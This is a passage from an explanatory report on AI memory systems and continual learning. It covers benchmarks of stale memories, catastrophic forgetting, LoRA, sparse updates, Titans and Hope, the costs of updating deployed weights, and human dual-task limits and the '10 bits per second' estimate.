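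The researchers tested four memory systems with GPT-4o writing the answers. The best scored 0.567 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the state of the project. When the researchers supplied exactly the right memories, the score rose to 0.804. GPT-4o is an old model, so the scores are dated, but the gap between them is more informative because only the memories differed.

Bian and colleagues also tried returning whole past sessions instead of the short facts extracted from them. This raised the score of Mem0, which stores extracted facts, from 0.514 to 0.609, and the score of A-mem, which organises its memories as linked notes, from 0.492 to 0.606. But when the researchers supplied the right material in both forms, the short facts scored 0.804 and the sessions 0.696. A short, accurate note is easier to use than a long transcript, but the transcript is the better choice if the system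 is likely to extract or retrieve the wrong notes.

### Tests that require an agent to use its past

He and colleagues built 701 tasks in which an agent (a model that takes actions, such as searching or buying) has to carry information from one session to the next. A shopping agent buys a television in one session and later has to choose a stand that fits it. A travel agent plans a trip for one person, and then five to eight others join with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. Other tasks add conditions to a web search one at a time, or divide the proof in a research paper into steps that depend on earlier results. On average, a task has about seven linked parts and takes 57 actions.

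The results below are for one small GPT-5 model with four kinds of memory. GraphRAG is a graph store.

| Task | Whole history in context | Embedding search | GraphRAG | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, fully solved | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel, fully solved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel, share of constraints met | 52% | 50% | 51% | 24% |
| Web search, fully solved | 6% | 23% | 4% | 24% |
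| Mathematics, fully solved | 21% | 25% | 23% | 18% |
| Physics, fully solved | 50% | 50% | 60% | 25% |

These scores are far below those on LongMemEval, but the zeros overstate the failure. Each travel plan has 30 slots, and a single mistake makes the whole plan count as failed. An agent that got 95% of the slots right would complete only 21% of individual plans, and would get every plan right for an even smaller share of groups. The physics set has only 20 problems, so GraphRAG's lead amounts to two problems. Stronger models than the one tested were already available, and some of the failures must come from weak planning or reasoning rather than memory.

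The share of travel constraints met is probably the best evidence here of what extraction loses. Systems that kept the original text, or a graph built from it, met about half of the constraints, while Mem0, which stores extracted facts, met about a quarter. ReasoningBank met almost none, because it stores general lessons from past work and the agent needs details such as which restaurant Rebecca chose. In web search, where the record of a session can exceed 120,000 tokens, agents did badly when given the whole history and much better with either Mem0 or embedding search. Whether selection helps therefore depends on how much there is to read and how exact the answer has to be.

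He et al. attribute part of the problem to the agent not having been trained together with its memory system, so it may write poor search queries or misuse what it retrieves. If so, better training could raise these scores without a new kind of memory store.

### When an old instruction lapses

Retrieval alone is not enough in Priya's case, because nobody told the assistant that she had stopped approving purchases. In June the manager wrote only, "Priya starts in recruitment on Monday. Can you help me write her a card?" Even with all the right memories, the assistant has to infer that someone else may now approve the spending.

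The old instruction has also only partly lapsed. The €5,000 limit probably still applies, but it is unclear who should approve orders now, because Priya might keep that responsibility until somebody replaces her. The best response to the laptop request is therefore to prepare the order, point out that Priya has changed jobs, and ask who should approve it. Ordering without any approval would be a worse mistake than sending the request to Priya.

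Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested 400 situations of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three kinds of question. For Priya, these would be:

- a direct question: "Does Priya still approve large purchases?"
- a false premise: "Since Priya approves large purchases, can you draft her a request?"
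- an ordinary request: "Please order the laptops."

Half of the situations work like hers, in that a change in one fact undermines a different one. On these, the systems gave acceptable answers at the following rates:

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history in context | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, whole history in context | 9% | 2% | 17% |
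| LightMem, the best existing memory system | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| CUPMem, the researchers' own system | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised the change when asked about it directly, but it mostly went along with a user who assumed that nothing had changed. A busy manager would probably make that assumption when asking a question. LightMem and CUPMem both used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than the other two, so differences between their scores and Gemini's can't be attributed to memory alone. LightMem and CUPMem can be compared fairly with each other, and the difference between their scores is very large.

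LightMem's records show that the failure began when the new information arrived. LightMem looked up the three most closely related older entries, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but it identified that entry as needing a change in only 3.3% of those cases. The old and new facts therefore both stayed in the store, with nothing to mark which was current. For direct questions, the new information was among the 20 retrieved entries in 77.5% of cases, but the outdated entry ranked first in 88.2%.

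CUPMem checks older memories when it writes a new one. On learning of Priya's new job, it would search for memories that might depend on her old job, including those about purchasing, and label each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. "Unknown" suits the memory of who approves purchases, since it stops the assistant from relying on Priya without inventing a successor. CUPMem still failed more than half of the ordinary requests, so blocking an old fact evidently doesn't ensure that the model acts on the new one.

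Some of the benchmark's right answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the test treats this as a sign that they no longer live there. A sensible assistant might suppose that the user was on holiday. Chao and colleagues had experts check every situation, but a model that hesitates to discard an old memory on such evidence isn't always wrong. They also created both CUPMem and the test, and models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better without CUPMem.

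### Memories that fail to appear, intrude or mislead

A stale fact produces a visible mistake, but when an assistant fails to bring up a relevant memory, the answer can look good and the user may never learn what was missing. Tests seldom catch this because, as *Connecting the Dots* (2026) argues, most ask for explicit recall and few require a system to work out what several memories mean together. To reduce these omissions, designers load a general summary into every chat or let the model search several times. Both methods raise the chance of including useless information as well as useful information.

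In OpenAI's example of an unwanted memory, a user at home in California asks for takeaway food that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore because it remembers a trip that has ended. Old information can also leak into an answer without causing an outright error. *MemOps* counts these leaks separately from outdated values. In one version of the test, GPT-4.1-mini had a rate of about 5% for outdated values and 26% for leaks. ChatGPT can show which memories it used, and users can tell it not to mention a subject again. Claude users can turn memory off for a single chat. Separate project memories also keep irrelevant material out, but they would have hidden the farewell card from an assistant working in a purchasing project.

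Errors in summaries may be the hardest to remove. If the manager says, "I think that supplier is about to go bust," a summary may record that the supplier is failing. Later summaries will then repeat this as fact, without the manager's name or doubt. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tested six memory systems, and all were worse at recalling where a fact came from than at recalling the fact itself. Deleting the original conversation doesn't remove the error, because OpenAI and Anthropic both keep memories from a deleted chat until the user deletes them separately.

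The usual answer is to link each memory to its source. In *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)*, Dorsey and Huggins (2026) go further and propose a store that never overwrites old experiences with new ones and keeps the source of anything it later reorganises. They haven't yet tested the idea. Frequent rewriting can disturb things the user wanted to keep fixed. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the newer summary disrupted saved memories that had served as standing instructions.

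No system in these tests handles every kind of failure well. A-mem scored highest of the six in the study of sources (95.5%) but lowest of the five existing memory systems in Chao and colleagues' test (5.1%). The two studies used different models to write the answers, which must explain part of the difference. Even so, a high score for remembering what a user said is weak evidence that an assistant would notice, in July, that Priya had moved.

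## Judging systems that learn from experience after training

A note about Priya's new job can help an assistant avoid sending her the wrong request, but it doesn't change the underlying model. A person who spends a year in purchasing learns what a suspicious invoice looks like, and years later, in a different job, she may spot one without looking anything up. For a model to gain this kind of knowledge from its work, its weights would probably have to change. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after initial training without losing earlier ones. Changing the weights is easy, but researchers have struggled for more than 35 years to do it without losing what the network already knew.

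### Why networks lose old knowledge

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that involved adding 1, then sums that involved adding 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because the loss can be sudden and almost complete, whereas people mostly forget gradually. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that modern language models still have this problem and that larger ones may forget more.

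It happens because the same weights hold many facts. Suppose a network predicts whether a drug causes a rash by multiplying each of the drug's three features by a weight and adding the results. Drug A has the features (1, 1, 0) and drug B has (0, 1, 1). They share the middle feature, which means "antibiotic". With weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the network gives drug A a score of 1, which is right because A causes a rash. It gives drug B a score of 0.5, but the score should be 0 because B doesn't cause a rash.

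Training changes each weight in proportion to its feature and to the error. Training on drug B alone moves the weights to (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). B's score is now 0, but A's score has dropped to 0.75, although the network saw nothing new about A. For a simple network like this one, a single training step has this effect on an old answer:

change in old output = −η × error × (x_old · x_new)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and the dot product measures how much the old and new inputs overlap. If the drugs shared no features, learning about one would not change the prediction for the other.

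The network can store both facts. Weights of (0.67, 0.33, −0.33) give the right score for each drug, and training that alternates between A and B gradually reaches them. A developer can therefore protect old knowledge by mixing old examples with the new ones. But a large model has learned from trillions of words, and repeating a useful share of them whenever a user teaches it something would be slow and expensive.

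### How the brain seems to manage

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems. Their theory of complementary learning systems holds that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a pattern of cells that overlaps little with other patterns. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly, through small changes over many experiences, and so picks up what they have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex over days or longer, mixed in with everything else the cortex is learning. This has the same effect as training on drugs A and B in turn.

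They illustrated the theory with a simulated network that had already learned some facts about plants and animals. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed penguins with the other examples, it learned more slowly but lost very little.

Evidence from brains also supports this. Damage to the hippocampus can cause amnesia like Henry Molaison's, and it often harms recent memories more than old ones, as one would expect if the cortex had already absorbed the older ones. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings that show the hippocampus replaying recent patterns of activity during short bursts called sharp-wave ripples, in time with slower rhythms in the sleeping cortex. It distinguishes this offline stage from an earlier one, which stabilises a fragile new memory soon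 after learning, while the person is still awake.

Some patients with hippocampal damage, however, lose detailed memories from decades earlier, and Nadel and Moscovitch argued in 1997 that vivid episodes may always depend on the hippocampus. If they are right, the cortex stores the gist of an experience while the detail stays in the hippocampus. The gist would still be enough for the purchasing clerk, who can recognise a bad invoice without remembering any particular earlier one.

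The notes and files of today's AI products resemble the fast half of this arrangement, because they store a new fact immediately without changing the others. The products lack a slow half that keeps learning from those notes after the model's release.

### Changing only a few weights

The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to freeze them and train a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this for each large matrix of weights W:

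W′ = W + BA

Training changes only the long, thin matrices B and A. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly. Transformer's article compares the add-on to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

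But while the add-on is active, the model applies BA to every input, including questions unrelated to the new material, so the add-on can cause a lot of forgetting even though it is small.

A sparse update tries to change only weights that other knowledge rarely uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, worked with models that contain memory layers, which are large tables of slots. Each input activates only a few slots. When the model learns a new fact, training updates only the slots that the fact activates strongly and that ordinary text seldom activates. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to choose them with TF-IDF, a scoring method from search engines. In its usual form, the score is:

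score = share of the new text's lookups × ln(reference batches ÷ reference batches that use the slot)

Suppose one slot receives 10% of the new text's lookups and appears in 10 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. It scores 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. Another slot receives 20% of the lookups but appears in 900 of the 1,000 batches, so it scores only 0.02. Training would change the first slot but not the second.

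Lin and colleagues compared three methods that had learned the same amount of new knowledge, and then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Their scores fell by the following amounts:

| Method | Fall in score on old knowledge |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory update | 11% |

These large differences suggest that which inputs an update affects matters more than how many weights it changes. But they come from experiments with factual questions, and a skill such as judging invoices may not fit into a few rarely used slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* adds memory layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting. Training all the weights taught the paper's models little and badly damaged their school mathematics. The paper also tests another way of scoring slots, which preserved old knowledge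 better when the new material gave only a weak training signal.

### Memory that trains while it reads

All of these updates happen in a separate training run. Titans, the Google design with a small memory network inside a larger model, updates that network while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, give the memory a simple task, which is to produce a token's value when it receives the token's key. The error on this task is:

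ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error shows how the memory would have to change to reduce it. They call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory's output was far from the value. The memory M then changes at each step *t* according to two rules:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The first rule combines the new surprise with some left over from earlier tokens, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. In the second rule, α sets how much of the old memory fades. The model learns during training how to compute η, θ and α from the text.

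As a rough example, suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and every key is 1. A token arrives with the value 10. The gradient is −20, so with θ = 0.1 the update is 2 and the memory becomes 2. The next token has the value 2, which the memory would already produce, so there is no new surprise. With η = 0.5, half of the last update, which is 1, carries over. With α = 0.1, a tenth of the old memory fades, so the memory becomes 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8.

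The models had between 170 million and 760 million weights and were trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best versions averaged 52.5% on tests of common sense, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer and 51.4% for the strongest competing hybrid. On the hardest of three needle-in-a-haystack tests, with 16,000 tokens, one version scored 95.2%, while three competing recurrent designs scored 0%. Without the forgetting rule, the memory network's accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%, presumably because stale material took up limited space.

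However, these tests only measure memory for the current text. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design in the same line of research, says that once the system clears its memory, what it learned typically doesn't carry over to a new, independent text. The paper therefore uses the term "test time memorization". A developer could keep the memory between sessions, but a good score on one long text doesn't predict how the system would perform after months of unrelated ones.

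Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design from its published description because Google had not released the code. The memory helped in their version too. In a film-recommendation task, it raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established system without it scored 0.45. They then froze the rest of the model and let only the memory keep learning from news articles. After 50 passes through the articles, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training it slowly got worse. They suspect that the memory changed in ways the frozen part couldn't use. The experiment is weak evidence about large models, since the networks were small and predicted fewer than 6% of hidden words correctly. But it separates the effect of learning from the other benefits of having a memory, which the original tests did not.

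Another approach, from *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), continues the model's ordinary training task as it reads. The model predicts each next token, and the error on each prediction updates some of its weights. Earlier training prepares it to learn well from these updates. At 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times faster than full attention and predicted text slightly better. It is meant to compress a long context, so it is more comparable to the key-value cache than to a person's years of experience.

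### Parts that change at different speeds

The same Google group went on to propose a model whose parts learn at several speeds. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every new token, and the other layers never change after training. The designers of Hope, the model in *Nested Learning*, filled the gap between these extremes with a chain of blocks. Each block collects its training signal for a set number of tokens, C, and then makes one update:

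θ_new = θ_old − Σηₜ∇ℓₜ (summed over the last C tokens)

If three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens would change the fastest block sixteen times, the next four times and the slowest once. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still have it, and the links between the blocks can help restore it. This resembles the division between hippocampus and cortex, but Behrouz and colleagues say they modelled only the first stage of consolidation, which happens during or soon after learning. Hope has no equivalent of sleep in which to replay old experiences.

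In the most relevant experiments, researchers converted some layers of Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights to this design, then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into categories that arrived in stages, including 150 types of customer request and 77 types of banking question. They did better than the same models learning from their context alone and two established methods for continual learning.

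Another test used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers and little written material. Each model learned both languages from texts in its context, one after the other, and then translated phrases into English. The ordinary model did well when it learned only one language, but far worse when it learned both in sequence. Each added level of memory reduced this loss, and with three extra levels the model almost matched the ordinary model's single-language scores. Of the Google experiments, this one most resembles a person learning one thing after another, although it involved only two languages and no long delay.

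The researchers also trained Hope from scratch with 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans. Removing the multi-speed blocks lowered its average by less than one point, so most of its lead on these tests came from other parts of the design. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. They regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity must lose some information to make room for more.

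### Testing a system after it has learned

A fair test has to follow a system through several rounds of learning and check its earlier abilities after each. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does this with a table of scores. After each stage of learning, the researchers test the system on every stage, including those still to come. In an invented example, an assistant learns purchasing, then travel, then contracts:

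| Tested after | Purchasing | Travel | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Learning purchasing | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Learning travel | 55 | 65 | 33 |
| Learning contracts | 52 | 50 | 60 |

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the system learned it. Here it is the average of 52 − 60 and 50 − 65, or −11.5, so the assistant has forgotten a good deal. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps with a task before the system has trained on it. Here it is the average of 42 − 40 and 33 − 30, or 2.5. An assistant that never learned anything would score zero on both measures, so they mean little without scores for how well it learned each task.

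The researchers used this method to compare eight ways of learning, all with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. SDFT, which trains the weights but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

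The ranking changed when old facts became false. The researchers collected facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and others that stayed the same. They also had the model read companies' annual filings, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. GRPO, in the table below, is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

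| Method | Facts that changed or stayed the same | Share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse |
| SDFT | Struggled with changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% |
| GRPO | Improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, without a matching loss elsewhere | Got worse |
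| Weight updates reset after each input | Hardly changed | Never rose clearly above the untrained model |

SDFT preserved old knowledge in the first experiment but did badly when the model had to replace some of it, much like an assistant that keeps sending orders to Priya. GRPO did better with new facts and worse with share prices, where a good prediction often earns no reward. The 62% warrants some caution because few later years were left to predict by the end of the sequence. The researchers also warn that the methods might rank differently with larger models.

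Their experiments cover learning and forgetting among related tasks well. A judgement about breadth also needs tests of use elsewhere and of harm to the model's general abilities. For an assistant that has spent a month checking invoices, a fuller test would include these four parts:

- Acquisition: it catches new false invoices that it missed before the month began.
- Retention: it still catches them after another month spent booking travel.
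- Transfer: it notices the same trick in an expense claim, although nobody has mentioned invoices.
- Damage: its mathematics, its writing and its refusals of dangerous requests are as good as they were.

Before the test, the tester should clear the assistant's context and remove any notes, since otherwise it could pass by looking things up. A copy with unchanged weights and good notes should then take the same test. If the copy does equally well, changing the weights has added cost and risk without any benefit.

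### Why companies keep the weights frozen

Even a method that passed all four parts would be difficult to offer commercially. A provider can serve many people cheaply because they all use the same weights, which lets the hardware process their requests together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user would prevent this. An 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so private copies for a million users would fill 16 petabytes. LoRA add-ons at the 0.4% ratio would be far more practical, at about 62 megabytes each, or 62 terabytes in all. Titans changes only its memory network, while Hope can change almost everything, and both need extra computation to update themselves as they read.

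It is harder to reduce the work that safety checks require. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification. Before and after release, a model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes outside approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes letting a compressed model learn by confining training to changes that don't alter the numbers in the released file. It presents a proof that training stays within this limit, but leaves one step in its wider argument open. This approach might satisfy a rule about files, but if the model has learned something, its behaviour has changed, and the old tests may no longer describe it.

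Users can also teach a model the wrong things. Transformer's article warns that hostile users could make a model racist if it learned from every piece of feedback, and that even well-meaning ones could make it lose its original training. If many people shared the updated weights, one person's private information might surface in another's conversation. A user can delete a note, but there is no simple way to delete one fact from the weights.

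For these reasons, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects the first uses to involve offline updates that a company makes and shares among many people. A firm might pay for a model trained on its own code, documents and internal messages. This would give the model a slow half somewhat like the cortex, though it would learn about the firm rather than any one employee.

### Whether notes can do the job

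How much continual learning matters depends on what a model can achieve without it. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast that it was a major obstacle. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer's article, which reports these views, also quotes people who think the question matters less. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world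 even without continual learning.

The practical case for notes is quite strong. After each job, a model can write a few short notes to load every time and longer documentation to consult when needed. If half of a million-token window is free for notes and the model adds 10,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it lasts 500. By then, there will probably be a newer model that can use and condense the notes. Developers can also train models to write better notes by rewarding notes that help a later copy of the model do its job. On this view, a language model already has the general skills and, like a new employee, mostly needs to learn how one office works.

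Critics reply that having notes is not the same as having expertise. *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to Leonard, the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who has to rely on his tattoos. Notes can hold only what the model can put into words, which leaves out much of a skill like feeling for a swollen gland. Practice also creates larger chunks. A page of notes about invoices doesn't obviously do this, because the model has to read and combine its contents again each time.

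In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a model that learns quickly by storing experiences outside its weights, then replays them during quiet periods and trains its core on what they have in common. The design closely follows the theory of complementary learning systems. The researchers argue that a frozen model can't adapt to deep changes in its work, and that a separate memory network like the one in Titans only moves the forgetting to another part of the system. The paper presents a position and a design but doesn't test a working system.

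The 2026 comparison of eight methods gives each side some support. Its researchers conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most settings. But GEPA kept only one set of instructions and rewrote it for each subject, so it was bound to lose some of the earlier instructions. A system that stored its finance notes separately and loaded them for finance questions might have kept its gains. The study also tested a written playbook on chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With the playbook, a 32-billion-weight model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Training the weights of the 8-billion-weight model on successful examples raised its score on three-step chains from zero to 40%. Both approaches did poorly on ten-step chains, of which the trained 8-billion-weight model completed only 6.7%.

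With less than three months of 2026 left, the published evidence doesn't support Douglas's prediction if a satisfying solution means a model whose weights keep improving safely while people use it. Researchers have greatly reduced forgetting in some experiments, but the methods that protect old knowledge best can be poor at correcting it. The memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still work by putting text into the context window. Companies may have better unpublished systems. If good notes count as a solution, his prediction looks more accurate, since ChatGPT's memory scores rose considerably between 2025 and 2026.

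Changing the weights could add breadth because the lessons would be available in every task without a search, just as an experienced clerk can spot a bad invoice without looking anything up. But these experiments mostly tested whether models kept what they had learned, and seldom whether it helped them with unrelated tasks.

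## Counting lines of thought that run at the same time

An experienced clerk may spot a bad invoice while she is on the phone to a supplier. She would probably say she was doing two things at once, and many people think of their plans, worries and half-finished ideas as all running together. Lines of thought are concurrent only if they overlap and affect one another, so switching quickly between the call and the invoice wouldn't count. Psychologists test for overlap by giving a person two very simple tasks almost simultaneously and timing the answers.

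### Two tasks a twentieth of a second apart

Suppose a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys with the left hand. Soon after, a letter appears, and they press one of two keys with the right hand. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter. The editorial *Multitasking* gives 50 milliseconds as an example of a short gap and 1,000 milliseconds as an example of a long one. People usually answer the tone at about the same speed whatever the gap, but they answer the letter more slowly as the gap gets shorter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

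The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing a response and moving. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perceiving and moving can mostly overlap with the other task, but people choose only one response at a time. The timeline below uses invented durations of 100 milliseconds to perceive, 200 to choose and 100 to move, with a gap of 50 milliseconds.

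| Milliseconds since the tone | Tone task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Perceiving | Letter has not appeared |
| 50–100 | Perceiving | Perceiving |
| 100–150 | Choosing | Perceiving |
| 150–300 | Choosing | Waiting |
| 300–400 | Pressing | Choosing |
| 400–500 | Finished | Choosing |
| 500–600 | Finished | Pressing |

The letter appears at 50 and the second key press ends at 600, so the response takes 550 milliseconds. It would take 400 on its own. The extra 150 is the wait:

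wait = (perceiving₁ + choosing₁) − (gap + perceiving₂), or zero if this is negative

With a gap of 100 the wait is 100, and with a gap of 1,000 there is none. While the tasks still compete, shortening the gap by some amount delays the second response by exactly that amount. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* attributes this prediction to the "single channel hypothesis". The prediction is demanding because it specifies the size of the delay, whereas a vaguer idea such as distraction would predict some slowing but not how much.

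### Whether people can make two choices at once

The tone task isn't completely independent of the letter task. *Two sources of task prioritization* describes experiments by Bernhard Hommel and others in which the second task affected the first response. For example, people might press the left-hand key for the tone faster if the letter also requires a key on the left. This requires the response to the letter to be partly active while the person is still choosing a response to the tone. The influence is limited, but it meets both parts of the definition of concurrency.

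Capacity-sharing models, which *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* summarises, hold that people can make both choices at once, but more slowly because the choices share a limited capacity. A strict bottleneck would then be the extreme case in which the first task takes all the capacity. People do seem to have some control over how they divide this capacity. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* reports that when Lehle and Hübner told people to process two tasks in parallel, the tasks interfered with each other more than when people were told to process them one at a time. In a follow-up, working serially took more effort, judging by heart rate and the skin's electrical activity. So people may work on one thing at a time partly to keep the tasks from interfering.

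But sharing can't explain all the results either. In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, people judged numbers and tones. If the two tasks shared capacity, a harder number judgement should have slowed the first response most at short gaps, when only part of that capacity was available for it. The researchers found no such pattern, although first responses did slow at short gaps, which a sharing model predicts and the simplest bottleneck model doesn't.

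Practice can eliminate the loss of performance from adding a second task. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* lists several ways this could happen, including making a task automatic, bypassing the bottleneck and shortening the time it takes to choose. Only some of these involve real concurrency. If practice cut the choice about the tone from 200 milliseconds to 50, that choice would end at 150 milliseconds, just as the person finished perceiving the letter. The choice about the letter would no longer have to wait, but the person would still make one choice at a time. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* reviews another explanation, that practice makes people better at loading the instructions for both tasks into working memory together. The title of the triple-task study indicates that adding a third task impairs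 performance again.

The clerk may therefore be checking the invoice while she talks, if checking has become automatic, or she may be checking it only when the conversation pauses. Pressing keys is very different from talking or checking an invoice. Still, if people have trouble choosing two keys at once, it would be surprising if they could weigh two arguments at once.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put a number on how slow all this is. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

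2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character of English text carries only about one bit because English is predictable. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they type random letters.

Typing might only measure how fast fingers move, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. One speedcuber inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 4.9 bits per second. Some of their other figures are higher, such as 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though they say the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language. The figure of 10 bits per second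 is best read as an order of magnitude. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how unpredictable a display was and how briefly people saw it, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second.

The sensory figure comes from the eye. Researchers can estimate how much information a cell transmits by comparing how much its output varies across different stimuli with its noise, which is how much the output varies when the same stimulus repeats. For one cone, a light-sensitive cell, this gives about 270 bits per second. An eye has 6 million cones, which together transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and conclude that the brain keeps about one bit in every 100 million.

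That ratio compares two different things. The input figure is the sum of what every cone could transmit, although neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, and using that figure makes the ratio ten times smaller. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the output figure counts only distinctions that change the result of the task, so a typist who hits a key a millisecond later produces no extra information by this measure.

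Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, but he called the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Pruszynski later published a commentary, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Even Matt Angle, writing for a brain-implant company with an interest in faster minds, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour consistently stay below 50 bits per second.

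Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to answer the idea that the brain unconsciously records everything it sees. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed a changed visual cortex, but they had learned only that lines fell within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. The calculation is a fair answer to that idea, but it has little bearing on how much unconscious processing goes on in any one second.

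A more basic problem with using the rate to judge breadth is that it measures how many alternatives a person's output distinguishes, which can be few even when a great deal went into that output. A doctor who chooses between two equally likely treatments produces one bit, whether she tosses a coin or draws on twenty years of cases. A low rate also doesn't show that thought is serial, since ten simultaneous lines of thought at one bit per second each would still total only ten bits per second. Meister told Scientific American, in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, that "we can have only one thought at a time". The paper supports this better with the refractory period and with research on chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one after another even though a player who could follow them all at once would have an enormous advantage.

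### What runs in parallel in a person

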